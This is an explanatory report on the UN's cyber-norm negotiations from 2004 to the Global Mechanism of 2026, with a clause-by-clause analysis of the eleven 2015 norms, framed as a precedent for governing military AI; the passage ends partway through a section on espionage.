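# UN cyber norms as a precedent for governing military AI

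## The UN cyber talks and the military AI question they are compared with

Since 2004, governments have negotiated at the United Nations over how states should behave when they use digital networks against one another. The UN calls the technology information and communications technologies (ICT); elsewhere the field is called cyber. The talks have produced eleven voluntary norms, an agreed statement that international law applies to what states do online, a worldwide directory of contact points for emergencies and, since March 2026, a permanent forum. Talks on artificial intelligence in armed forces started later and have produced much less agreed text. Diplomats and scholars who work on military AI often look to the cyber record, some for a model to copy and others for a warning about how little voluntary rules achieve.

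### State cyber operations and the search for rules

In a state cyber operation, a government or a group working for it uses code or network access against computer systems in another country. Espionage copies information and leaves the system running. Disruption temporarily stops a system, for instance by locking its data or flooding it with traffic. Destruction does lasting damage to data or machinery, as the Stuxnet malware did to centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

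In a typical case from July 2025, Microsoft reported that hackers, some linked to the Chinese state, had used a flaw previously unknown to the company to break into SharePoint servers, which organisations use to share documents. According to RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a set of expert comments from a London defence think tank, the hackers reportedly entered hundreds of organisations, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons.

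An intrusion of this kind may be only espionage, but the intruder can use the same access to shut a system down later, and the victim cannot easily tell which the intruder intends. At a UN session in February 2025, the United States accused China of "wide-scale pre-positioning" in the networks of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. It alleged that China had gained access in advance so that it could do harm in a crisis. China's delegate replied by asking the United States to assure the world that it had never done the same.

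Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 with a draft resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly committee for disarmament and international security. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), and then passed annual resolutions asking members for their views. The first reasons for taking up the subject were general. In a draft UN report (2020), the chair of a later working group recalled that the 1998 resolution had treated the spread of information and communications technology as a matter that concerned the entire global community and called for broad cooperation.

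Sharper reasons came later, in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015). Experts from 20 states noted that a number of governments were developing ICT capabilities for military purposes and that their use in future conflicts was becoming more likely. They called the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure "both real and serious". They also worried that a government might misjudge who had attacked it and why, because attacks happen fast, are hard to trace, and can come from criminals and terrorists as well as states. The forecast about conflict had come true by the time of the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), in which states recorded the use of ICT in conflicts in different regions, with effects on civilians as well as military forces.

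### Law, norms, confidence-building and capacity-building

*Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the outcome of the talks as a framework with five pillars. One is a shared understanding of threats, which describes the problem. The other four are international law, voluntary norms, confidence-building measures and capacity-building. They commit states in quite different ways, and a claim that "the UN has rules for cyberspace" can refer to any of these four.

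Binding law consists of the treaties that states have joined and customary law, which is practice that states follow because they regard it as legally required. A state that breaks binding law commits a wrongful act and owes the injured state a remedy, such as ending the conduct or making reparation. The UN cyber groups have affirmed that existing law, above all the UN Charter, covers the use of ICT, but they have made no new binding law. They have left open whether states should one day negotiate a treaty, which some states want.

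A voluntary norm is an expectation about conduct. The United Nations report of 2015 says that norms "reflect the expectations of the international community" and allow it to assess what states do and intend. A state does not break the law merely by ignoring a norm, and any consequences it faces are political. Norms also do not forbid what the law allows. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), written by 25 experts, says that norms and existing law "sit alongside each other". States also wanted to ensure that a voluntary norm would not weaken a legal duty. The summary in *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report*, from Digital Watch, an observatory that follows internet diplomacy, records their agreement that norms do not replace or alter binding obligations.

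The verb often indicates whether a provision is a requirement or a recommendation. In UNODA's summary of the 2015 report, states "must not" use proxies to commit unlawful acts with ICT, but they "should seek to ensure" that non-state groups do not commit such acts from their territory.

Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, name three conditions that help a norm take hold: key states can accept it, others can check whether a state complies, and there is some way to enforce it. Consensus at the UN is evidence for only the first condition. States can also write a norm into a treaty later, which makes it law.

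Confidence-building measures are practical steps with the more modest aim of keeping one state from misreading another. The experts of 2015 began their list of measures with a directory of officials to call in a serious incident. Two governments can use such a directory even if they disagree completely about which operations are acceptable.

Capacity-building is help with skills, institutions, laws and equipment. Without it, some governments cannot follow certain norms. For example, a government that cannot detect an attack launched from its own territory cannot stop it. The 2015 experts conceded that developing countries might be unable to carry out the recommended measures until they had adequate capacity. The categories overlap somewhat. In the 2025 United Nations report, for instance, states described capacity-building as an important confidence-building measure.

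### The UN bodies since 2004

The UN has used three formats for its cyber talks. The six Groups of Governmental Experts (the cyber expert groups) had between 15 and 25 members, each from a different state, and the UN chose them with geographical balance in mind. The "experts" were government officials. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2005) lists diplomats from several foreign ministries, a South African major-general and an official from Britain's trade department. The two Open-Ended Working Groups (the cyber working groups) were open to every UN member, as is their permanent successor, which diplomats call the Global Mechanism. All these bodies have worked by consensus, so a text passes only if no participant blocks it.

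| Body | Dates | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert group | 2004–2005 | 15 states | No consensus |
| Second expert group | 2009–2010 | 15 states | Consensus report calling for dialogue on norms and for confidence-building |
| Third expert group | 2012–2013 | 15 states | Consensus report: international law applies to ICT |
| Fourth expert group | 2014–2015 | 20 states | Consensus report with the eleven norms |
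| Fifth expert group | 2016–2017 | 25 states | No consensus |
| Sixth expert group | 2019–2021 | 25 states | Consensus report with guidance on each of the eleven norms |
| First working group | 2019–2021 | All UN members | Consensus report in March 2021 |
| Second working group | 2021–2025 | All UN members | Three annual reports and a final report by consensus; agreement on a permanent forum |
| Global Mechanism | Since March 2026 | All UN members | First substantive session in July 2026 |

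Four of the six expert groups and both working groups reached agreement. The first expert group explained its failure only by citing "the complexity of the issues involved". A group of twenty governments cannot commit all 193 UN members, so the General Assembly had to bring the expert reports to the wider membership. In December 2015 it unanimously called on all members to be guided by the fourth group's report in their use of ICT.

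Unlike everything above it in the table, the Global Mechanism has no end date. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes a five-year cycle, with a plenary and meetings of two smaller thematic groups in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. States can change how the forum works at the review, but the forum does not need to be renewed. Delegates elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as the first chair on 30 March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). UNODA's calendar lists the first meetings of the two thematic groups, one on specific challenges in ICT security and the other on capacity-building, for 7–11 December 2026.

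### Military AI and the forums that discuss it

Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, summarises the uses that states listed when the UN Secretary-General asked them. These uses, most of which are not weapons, include intelligence and surveillance, support for commanders' decisions, cyber defence, logistics, training and threat detection.

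Autonomous weapon systems are a narrower category than military AI, covering only weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software that sifts surveillance data and proposes targets to an officer is military AI, but it is not an autonomous weapon if the officer decides whether to strike. In practice, outsiders can find it hard to tell how much a human decided. Sweijs and Romansky cite "The Gospel" and "Lavender", which Israel used in Gaza, and note that it is an open question how far the programs influenced or even determined the choice of targets.

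Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but have given growing attention to military AI more broadly only since 2023. When the Secretary-General asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states replied, while 31 replied to the equivalent request on other military uses of AI in 2025. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that states have either more capacity to address autonomous weapons or better-developed positions on them.

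Four forums matter most for the comparison with cyber:

- The autonomous weapons group has met in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers.
- The REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) are a series of conferences outside the UN that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023.
- The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a non-binding statement that the United States launched in 2023 and that other states can endorse.
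- The military AI resolutions are General Assembly texts that the Netherlands and South Korea have sponsored since 2024; the second called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

The autonomous weapons group is also formally a "Group of Governmental Experts", but unlike the cyber expert groups, it is open to all parties to its convention. Those parties can turn its work into a new, legally binding protocol, whereas the cyber expert groups could only study and recommend.

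Some of the same people work on cyber and AI diplomacy, though so far only on the civilian side of AI. López, who chairs the Global Mechanism, also co-chairs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met in July 2026. Bruun and colleagues explain that states limited that forum's mandate to non-military AI, and that the UN keeps military and non-military AI clearly apart.

### Features the two fields share

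Arms control has traditionally focused on physical objects. Governments declare their stocks, inspectors count missiles, and monitors watch the few kinds of plant that can produce material for a nuclear bomb. Sweijs and Romansky report the view that treaties of this type, such as those on nuclear and chemical weapons, cannot serve as the template for military AI, because its inputs and uses are harder to trace and governments do not control them alone. If that view is right, the precedent has to come from elsewhere, and cyber is the obvious candidate. The argument establishes that negotiators in the two fields face similar obstacles, but whether the same remedies would work depends on how they have performed in cyber.

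Military AI and cyber operations both rely on software that is easy to spread, and a trained AI model is nearly as easy to share as malicious code is to copy. Sweijs and Romansky give the example of YOLO, a family of programs that recognise objects in images, which anyone can download from a public website. They expect controls on such inputs to be as difficult as earlier attempts to control the internet, because the inputs are scattered and easy to replace. They see a partial exception in the specialised chips needed to train large AI models, which governments can try to restrict because they are physical goods, although older processors are often enough to run a trained model.

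Cold War treaties typically limited the number of weapons, such as warheads, that each side could have. That approach does not work for cyber operations or military AI, because whether software counts as a weapon depends on how it is used. The same intrusion tool can test a network's defences or break them, and the same image-recognition program can sort holiday photographs or find tanks.

Both technologies also have large civilian markets, and private firms build much of the technology. Businesses own and operate much of the critical infrastructure that states promise to spare, and in the SharePoint case a company, not a government, told the public about the intrusion. According to Sweijs and Romansky, the design and production of AI applications is concentrated in private companies, and armed forces struggle to match their money and talent. A rule that binds only defence ministries would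 therefore miss many of the technology's developers, while extending it to cover them would also affect ordinary commerce.

The remaining similarity is secrecy. Governments seldom admit to cyber operations, partly because a target that learns of a method can fix the vulnerability it exploits. Armed forces also have reasons to hide what their AI can do, and the technology makes this easy. Sweijs and Romansky note that a system with AI may look the same as one without it, that operators can switch between AI and non-AI modes, and that a software update can change a system after an inspector has left.

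## How the UN groups were set up and how they reached consensus

The General Assembly could create a UN cyber group by majority vote. Once the group existed, it could adopt a report only if no member objected. Members that had opposed creating the group could therefore still block its reports.

### From mandate to endorsement

A group starts as a draft resolution in the First Committee. One or more governments propose it, the committee approves it with or without a vote, and the full General Assembly adopts it. The resolution contains the mandate, the list of tasks the group may work on, and usually sets the group's size, duration and decision rule. Governments argue over the wording because delegates will cite it for years. In resolution 75/240, which created the second working group in December 2020, the Assembly asked the group to develop rules and norms further "as a priority" and, if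 necessary, to change them or add new ones. It also asked the group to establish "regular institutional dialogue", the UN's phrase for continuing talks. The permanent forum grew out of that clause, which the UNODA text of the 2025 final report quotes.

The UN then picks the members of an expert group. A working group needs no selection, since every member state may take part.

A chair runs the meetings and drafts the text. Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador, chaired all eleven substantive sessions of the second working group. He sent delegations guiding questions before each session, heard their statements, and wrote drafts that they tried to amend. Seven sessions were mainly for discussion, and the other four were for negotiating a report. In the last round he issued a "zero draft", two revisions and a final version, according to Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity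 permanent mechanism is born* (2025), a commentary from a digital rights organisation.

Gafoor secured agreement on general principles first and left harder matters, such as the subjects of the new forum's thematic groups, until near the end. This method reduced the risk of early deadlock, according to *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (Mráz and Filipová, 2026), a chapter in the volume edited by Dominioni and Persi Paoli.

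Consensus requires less than unanimous approval. A government that dislikes a passage can let the report through and record its reservations in an "explanation of position". The UN issued a compendium of these statements for the July 2025 report. States can also make some decisions without meeting, using a "silence procedure" in which the chair circulates a proposal with a deadline and it passes if nobody objects in time. The second working group settled its rules on outside participants this way in April 2022 and formally adopted them three months later.

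The report then goes to the General Assembly. In Resolution 70/237, adopted in 2015, the Assembly called on all members to be guided by the fourth expert group's report. The resolution created no legal duty, but it was now harder for governments without a seat in the group to dismiss the norms as other countries' work, since they had joined the Assembly's consensus on them.

The Assembly used the same method for the two 2021 reports, in resolution 76/19 and a separate decision. States could then treat the successive reports as one "cumulative and evolving framework", as they call it in the 2025 final report. A new group did not have to reargue whether the norms existed, though its delegates spent much of their early sessions reaffirming them.

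### The 2018 split

The fifth expert group broke up in 2017 without a report, largely because its members disagreed about international law. In 2018 Russia proposed a working group open to all UN members, and the United States proposed a sixth expert group with limited membership. The General Assembly adopted both resolutions that December. Mráz and Filipová give the votes as 119 to 46, with 14 abstentions, for the working group and 138 to 12, with 16 abstentions, for the expert group.

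The resolutions' leading sponsors were rivals, but at least 64 of the UN's 193 members, about a third, must have voted for both.

The experts met in private, while the working group was more open. The public could read states' written submissions and drafts on UNODA's website and watch the main sessions online, and the working group's successor continued this practice. Openness lets small and excluded states follow the debate, but it also means that delegates who try out a concession do so in front of every other government.

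Both groups reached consensus in 2021. The 25 experts wrote guidance on how to carry out each of the eleven norms. In the working group, the whole UN membership endorsed the existing framework, but the chair had to put many further proposals in his own summary, outside the agreed report. These results allow only a rough comparison of the two formats, because the expert group's members also sat in the working group and each group knew what the other was doing.

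All UN members could take part in the second working group, but fewer than half spoke at any one session. The number ranged from 71 to 92, according to *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026). This count leaves out states that let a body such as the European Union speak for them, so it understates how many governments were represented.

Running two groups at once burdened small diplomatic missions, which had to cover the same subject twice. It was also unclear what would happen if the groups disagreed. Because of these problems, many states later insisted on a single forum.

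The Assembly created a second working group before the first had finished. Russia, China and 16 other states proposed the new group in late 2020, with a five-year mandate, and the First Committee approved their draft by 104 votes to 50, with 20 abstentions. When the Assembly voted, states were still discussing whether they wanted a permanent body, which France and other governments had suggested under the name Programme of Action.

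### The working group of 2021–2025

The rival plans came from a disagreement about what the talks were for. Supporters of the Programme of Action mainly wanted to help governments carry out the norms they had already accepted. Russia, Iran and others preferred to keep the working-group format and wanted room for new norms and a binding treaty. Many delegations, including those of India, the United Kingdom and South Africa, said the two aims were compatible. Others avoided using either plan's name because doing so had become a way of taking sides.

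The first annual progress report, in July 2022, recorded no agreement on the future forum's design. That December the dispute returned to the General Assembly, which again adopted two competing resolutions:

- France and 73 other sponsors won approval, by 156 votes to 7 with 14 abstentions, for a resolution that advanced the Programme of Action and, by Mráz and Filipová's account, provided for a conference in 2026 to establish it.
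- Russia and 27 other sponsors won approval, by 112 votes to 52 with 8 abstentions, for a resolution that told states to work out any such proposal inside the working group and by consensus.

At least 75 states voted for both resolutions, which together could have produced a second pair of parallel forums after 2025. Mráz and Filipová say this created sustained pressure to settle on a single forum. By the next session, in March 2023, Russia and other states were speaking in favour of a permanent forum.

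In the second annual report, in July 2023, states agreed that the successor would be a "single-track, State-led, permanent mechanism" reporting to the First Committee. UNODA had by then compiled the views of about 40 governments on how it might work, and delegates began to discuss its parts separately. In an annex to the third annual report, in July 2024, they settled most of these parts, including the consensus rule, the review cycle and the seat in New York.

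The provisional name, "Open-Ended Action-Oriented Permanent Mechanism", was itself a compromise. "Open-ended" came from the working groups and "action-oriented" from the Programme of Action. The final name dropped both phrases.

Over the whole process, states delivered 3,210 statements and submitted 198 working papers. A year before the end, they had already agreed to create the new forum and on its basic shape, leaving only a short list of contested points for July 2025.

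### The bargain of July 2025

States disagreed over how to divide the forum's detailed work. France, Canada and the European Union wanted thematic groups organised around practical problems, each drawing on law, norms and capacity-building as needed. Russia, China and Singapore favoured groups that matched the pillars of the framework. Others, including Egypt, Switzerland and South Africa, wanted practical groups alongside one on legal or normative questions.

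Gafoor's first revision included a group on international law, and his second left it out. According to Global Partners Digital, some European states and the United States worried that such a group would become a place to promote a treaty. Their worry is understandable, since Russia and Iran had openly argued for one. Several African states replied that a space for discussion did not commit anyone to an outcome. By objecting, states that say existing law is sufficient also turned down a standing forum for working out how that law applies.

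The table sets out the main proposals that did not survive, or survived only in part.

| Proposal | Supporters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Thematic group on international law | Several African states, among others | Left out; states can still discuss law in plenary and in the other groups |
| Mandate to negotiate binding rules | Russia, Iran and others | No mandate, but no bar on raising the idea |
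| UN mechanism for cooperation on attribution | China | Left out |
| Wider access for companies, academics and civil society | Canada, Chile and a cross-regional group | States keep the power to object; the chair can hold consultations |

Mráz and Filipová add that states failed to agree on a detailed review of how each government carries out the framework. The lack of a review protected states that guard their domestic affairs from outside scrutiny, just as the lack of a mandate to write a treaty protected states that feared one.

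Global Partners Digital also complains that the chair removed wording, taken from earlier consensus reports, that reaffirmed that international law applies, along with a reference to a 2024 resolution of the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent on protecting civilians from ICT activities in armed conflict. The first part of this complaint is too broad, because the adopted report's overview still reaffirms that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, "is applicable and essential" to peace and stability in the ICT environment. The report lost more specific passages, including the reference to the Red Cross resolution, which would have given later delegates a starting point for work on the law of war.

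The group adopted its report on 11 July 2025. Delegates had agreed on the text by 11 a.m., unusually early for a final day, and Global Partners Digital suspects that they had settled for the lowest common denominator. It describes a tired process in which many states spent the first two days of the session repeating familiar positions. It partly blames governments that support existing law, which it says failed to defend their position and so left more room for treaty proposals.

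Mráz and Filipová call the result "architecture-first" because states agreed on the structure and procedures of a forum but left open what its thematic groups should produce. They think the ambiguity was necessary because it let states join the consensus without giving up their aims. But it also left the new forum with the old disagreement about its purpose.

### How the Global Mechanism works

The General Assembly endorsed the final report in resolution 80/16 on 1 December 2025. It did so without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's *Open-ended Working Group on Security of and in the Use of Information* (2025), so the forum had a less contested start than either working group. The forum is a subsidiary body of the Assembly, and UNODA is its secretariat.

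Each year's plenary lasts five days and follows the five pillars of the framework. The two thematic groups are for more detailed work. According to the final report, a typical thematic group meeting could open with briefings from experts nominated by states, then discuss a few specific issues, and end with draft recommendations. Delegates can attend these meetings online or in person. UN practice treats such hybrid meetings as informal, so the thematic groups can propose measures, but only the plenary can adopt them.

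Three chairs will serve in the first cycle, two for two years each and the third for the review year. The review conference, due in 2030, will decide the number and subjects of the thematic groups for the following four years. Between reviews, the plenary can set up temporary groups.

Global Partners Digital warns that so many layers could duplicate one another's work and that governments with few diplomats may be unable to follow them all. States still chose a simpler structure than a few governments had proposed, which would have included two plenaries a year as well as working groups and review conferences.

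The organisational session of 30–31 March 2026 confirmed this structure. It produced no substantive outcome and was not meant to, but it revealed a dispute about how widely the consensus rule applies. Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) reports that Russia, supported by Iran, insisted that the thematic groups work strictly by consensus in everything, including their agendas, recommendations and dealings with outside organisations. On that reading, one government could stop an informal group from even discussing a topic.

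At the first substantive plenary, on 20–24 July 2026, states adopted an agenda for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries without objection, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The chair, Egriselda López, confirmed Australia and Egypt as leaders of the thematic group on specific challenges, and Malaysia and the Netherlands as leaders of the group on capacity-building. Most delegations welcomed the choices, but some, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, argued that all members should elect the leaders or explicitly agree on them, rather than have the chair appoint them.

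López also announced a schedule for preparing the thematic groups' work, with a proposal on topics by late August, a pool of experts and guiding questions, which Gafoor had also used. The groups' first meetings, planned for December 2026, will both focus on protecting critical infrastructure, according to *Fostering gender-responsive approaches and human rights at the UN Global Mechanism*, an article by APC, a civil society network that planned to attend. The first group is to look at threats to this infrastructure from new technology, and the second at the basic capacities states need to protect it.

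A concrete theme may help with the problem of overlap, since delegates can discuss hospitals or power grids without first deciding whether the forum is meant to write new rules. By the July plenary, however, states had agreed only on who would lead the discussion and on its broad subject.

### Access for companies and civil society

Private firms help run networks and find intrusions, but companies, universities and campaign groups, which the UN calls "stakeholders", have had to fight for a place in the talks. Delegates from France, the United States, Iran and China have all said that stakeholders should have "a voice, not a vote". States broadly agree on this but dispute which stakeholders should be heard.

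In the first working group, states' objections kept the vast majority of interested organisations out of the formal sessions. Disagreement over access then prevented the second group from adopting a programme of work at its organisational session in June 2021. Few delegates disputed the programme itself, but adopting it would have closed the session and made it harder to reopen the rules on access.

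Gafoor's compromise of April 2022 kept the basic procedure. An organisation without UN accreditation could apply to attend, and any state could block it by objecting. He asked states to object "judiciously" and invited them to give him a general reason, but did not require one. Admitted organisations could attend formal sessions, submit papers and speak at one dedicated meeting per session. Only states could negotiate and make decisions.

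Global Partners Digital reports that Russia and China led repeated objections, which could not be challenged and did not have to be explained. Some governments also stayed away from the dedicated meetings. In July 2025, some governments called for a review of organisations already accredited with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which would have broken with past practice. Speakers at that session several times described stakeholders as proxies for states.

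Governments on the other side proposed loosening the rules. Canada and Chile coordinated a cross-regional group's paper on how outside organisations could participate more meaningfully. Portugal and others favoured deciding by majority vote when only a few states objected to an applicant. This would have stopped a single state from blocking an organisation's attendance, while decisions on substance would still have required consensus. Other states preferred less formal rules for the thematic groups, where technical expertise matters most.

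States adopted none of these ideas in full. The July 2025 report keeps the power to object, adds provisions meant to make objections more transparent, and lets the chair hold consultations when an objection arises. Mráz and Filipová present the additions as improving transparency. Global Partners Digital sees only one real gain, a firmer timetable for telling applicants the status of their applications.

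The first year's experience fits the more pessimistic reading. UNIDIR reports that objections also kept some applicants out of the July 2026 plenary. Canada, Norway and Italy were among those who said there that the exclusions deprived the forum of expertise. Defenders of the objections answered that the agreed rules allow them and that they help keep the discussions from becoming politicised. That argument has some force where an organisation speaks for a government, but it is hard to assess in any given case because an objecting state does not have to make its reasons public.

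### The case for consensus and the case against it

The norms are voluntary, so they can only work if the states able to break them accept them. A majority vote would show that most governments wanted a norm, but not that the outvoted minority meant to follow it. For that reason, many states that otherwise disagree, including China, Israel, South Africa and the United Kingdom, have defended consensus.

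Dominioni and Persi Paoli view the result favourably. They note that the second working group adopted three annual reports and a final one while the war in Ukraine and other crises were worsening relations between its members. They credit Gafoor's gradual approach, delegates who quietly brokered compromises, and technical papers from the UN secretariat. They think progress is possible in a hostile climate if delegations have enough time, guidance and support. Their own institute gave the working group substantive support, so they are assessing a process that it helped to run. They also acknowledge that the argument over whether to develop or implement the framework slowed the talks, and that many governments avoided ambitious measures that might intrude on their sovereignty.

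Devanny (2025), in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, argues that the celebration in July 2025 was out of proportion to the achievement. Devanny, who teaches war studies at King's College London, finds the twenty-year record "arguably unimpressive" apart from capacity-building. He does not deny that diplomats work hard, but he doubts whether their agreement reflects what their governments will do. Citing the security researcher Dave Aitel, he points out that governments also disagree internally, with military and intelligence agencies protecting their freedom to run operations while diplomats negotiate norms. If so, even full consensus in New York is weak evidence of how states will behave. Devanny expects more from bilateral, regional and other small groups, whose members disagree less.

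Devanny's argument is stronger as a criticism of what the norms achieve than as a case against a universal forum. A small group of like-minded states can agree faster, but it does so by leaving out the governments whose operations worry it most. He proposes putting outside pressure on those governments, which does not require their consent. A universal forum can run alongside this approach, though he fears that UN initiatives will duplicate existing ones.

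The rule also affects what states write. Language that everyone has already accepted is the easiest to get accepted again. The final report reflects this, with many footnotes in its passages on threats and capacity-building citing the previous year's annual report. Repetition helps by making it harder for a government to claim later that a commitment has lapsed. But it takes up negotiating time, and the dispute over the legal language in July 2025 showed that one side can still reopen wording from past reports.

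Delegations disagree about what consensus requires. Some have argued that it should not give every state a veto, and Brazil warned that misuse of the rule could lead to gridlock. The final report kept consensus as the basis for the Global Mechanism's work and provided no explicit alternative for cases where states cannot reach it.

That gap matters more because the Global Mechanism is permanent. When the fifth expert group failed in 2017, states went back to the General Assembly and created new groups by majority vote. Each group's mandate had an end date, so states had to decide what came next. The Global Mechanism has no end date, so its members avoid divisive votes like those of 2018, 2020 and 2022, but they also lose a regular chance to get around a blockage. Its thematic groups, however, have a mandate only until the review conference in 2030, which has to decide on their successors.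 If the conference also works by consensus, a single objector could block that decision and leave the forum with only its plenary. The Assembly could still vote to create a separate body, but that would produce the parallel tracks that states spent four years trying to avoid.

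## The eleven norms of 2015, clause by clause

The Global Mechanism inherited eleven norms that the fourth expert group wrote in 2015. No UN group has since agreed on a twelfth. Global Partners Digital's *Unpacking the GGE's framework on responsible state behaviour*, a guide for human rights campaigners, distinguishes between "negative" norms, which cover what a state should refrain from doing, and "positive" norms, which cover what it should do.

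| Norm | In plain words | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| (c) | Do not knowingly let anyone use your territory for internationally wrongful acts with ICT | Restraint |
| (f) | Do not unlawfully damage or impair another country's critical infrastructure | Restraint |
| (k) | Do not harm another state's authorised emergency response teams, which handle ICT incidents, or use your own for malicious activity abroad | Restraint |
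| (a) | Cooperate on measures that make ICT more stable and secure, and prevent harmful practices | Positive act |
| (b) | After an incident, weigh all relevant information, including the context, the difficulty of attribution and the consequences | Positive act |
| (d) | Consider how best to share information, help one another and prosecute criminal and terrorist uses of ICT | Positive act |
| (e) | Respect UN resolutions on human rights online and on privacy | Positive act |
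| (g) | Protect your own critical infrastructure | Positive act |
| (h) | Answer appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, including requests to curb attacks coming from your territory | Positive act |
| (i) | Take reasonable steps to secure the supply chain, and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions | Positive act |
| (j) | Encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly, and share information about remedies | Positive act |

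Only norms (c), (f) and (k) contain the words "should not", but this wording does not fully separate prohibitions from duties to act. Under norm (c), a government has to act once it learns of an attack from its territory. Norm (e) involves both avoiding abuses, such as unlawful mass surveillance, and protecting people's rights.

Most of the positive norms do little to restrict what a government can do. A government that secures its own power grid under norm (g) benefits regardless of what its rivals do. Under norm (f), however, it gives up something it could do to a rival and cannot easily check whether the rival has done the same.

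### What norm (f) covers and what it lets through

Norm (f) comes closest of the eleven to banning cyberattacks. Under it, a state should not carry out or knowingly support ICT activity that breaches its international legal obligations and that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its use in serving the public. Each qualifier excludes some operations from the norm.

The words "conduct or knowingly support" cover a government's own operations and some of the help it gives to others. "Knowingly" applies only to the help. A government that gives a hacking group money and tools, but never asks which targets the group will choose, can say it did not knowingly support an attack on a hospital. The 2015 text does not specify how much a government must know. In 2025, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a checklist for carrying out the norms, which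 leaves each government to interpret the phrase for itself.

The phrase "contrary to its obligations under international law" is the largest loophole in norm (f). The norm does not apply to lawful operations, however much damage they do. In an armed conflict, for example, a power station that supplies an army may be a lawful target. In peacetime, a state may call its operation a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that international law permits in order to make another state stop a breach. Governments also disagree about which operations short of armed force are unlawful, so a government that considers few of them unlawful can read the norm as prohibiting only those few.

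If norm (f) covers only what the law already forbids, its main addition is political. It singles out critical infrastructure, and a victim can accuse another government of breaking a specific commitment without bringing a legal case. But the accused government can reply that it broke no law, which turns the dispute into a legal one.

Norm (f) does not make clear whether it covers accidental harm. Malware can spread beyond its target, so a state that releases it against a military network may disable another country's hospitals without meaning to. The norm refers to activity that "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure or "otherwise impairs" it. "Intentionally" can be read as applying to both verbs or only to the first, in which case the norm also covers unintended disruption. The 2021 expert guidance on the norms repeats the wording without settling the point.

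Damage and impairment are also matters of degree, and ASEAN lets each government decide what counts as either. A blackout surely qualifies, while a website that loads slowly for an hour probably does not. Access alone appears to count as neither. An intruder who copies a grid operator's files, or installs dormant code that could shut the grid down, has not yet damaged or impaired the grid's operation.

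The boundary of "critical infrastructure" is just as uncertain, because each state designates its own. In their 2021 UN report, the experts listed health care, energy, water, finance, transport, telecommunications and electoral processes among their examples, and said that states could designate others. An attacker may not know what its target has designated. For such cases, *A UN Effect?* (Pawlak, 2026) suggests that European Union members could use the EU's own lists of critical sectors as a guide to what is off limits.

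These qualifiers make norm (f) narrow, but a government that deliberately cut off power to another country's towns in peacetime, with no legal justification, would breach it on almost any reading.

### Norm (c) and the meaning of "knowingly"

Norm (c) covers only internationally wrongful acts, so it does not automatically apply to an ordinary crime committed through a country's servers. But the 2021 experts applied it to non-state groups as well as states.

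The experts expected a government to act once it knew of a wrongful act or another state had notified it in good faith. They did not expect it to monitor all ICT activity on its territory, so a government that doesn't look can avoid the norm until another state notifies it. It then has to take reasonable steps "within its capacity". If it lacks the capacity, it may consider asking other states or companies for help. This allowance is fair to poor countries, but it also gives an unwilling government a plausible excuse for not acting.

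The EU reads the duty more strictly. In a 2024 declaration that Pawlak quotes, its members held that a state is legally obliged to act once it knows, or ought to have known, that others are using its infrastructure to violate another state's rights. Kastelic's study of the second working group, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (2026), records that Iran also described this as a legal duty, while Israel treated it as a voluntary expectation.

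### What the 2021 guidance added

The 2021 experts kept the text of the norms and added several paragraphs of explanation under each, which they called an "additional layer of understanding". The most practical addition describes what governments could do in an incident.

Under norm (c), the affected state notifies the state from which the activity comes. That state acknowledges the message and makes every reasonable effort to help establish whether a wrongful act has occurred. Acknowledging the message does not mean accepting the allegations in it, and an attack from a state's territory does not by itself make that state responsible. A government can therefore reply without appearing to admit guilt.

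For norm (h), the experts suggested common templates for requesting and offering help, and they did not expect the helping state to guarantee a result. For norm (b), they listed evidence to weigh before drawing conclusions, including an incident's technical features, scale and wider context, and the results of talks between the states concerned. For norm (j), they proposed that governments consider legal protection for researchers who look for security flaws. They noted that many states class their emergency response teams as critical infrastructure, which brings those teams under norm (f) as well as norm (k).

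The experts' most demanding suggestion was about norm (f). They encouraged states to adopt policies and laws requiring "comprehensive review and oversight" of any of their own operations that might affect another country's critical infrastructure. If a government followed this advice, an official would have to consider the norm before an operation went ahead. But the guidance is even softer than the norms. The experts mostly listed things that states "could" or "may" do, and they left the qualifiers in norm (f) undefined.

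### Espionage, dormant access and other omissions

None of the eleven norms mentions cyber espionage or electoral interference, although Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms* says they include a commitment to refrain from both. Norm (f) may protect voting systems if a state designates them as critical infrastructure, but it does not cover stealing a candidate's emails.

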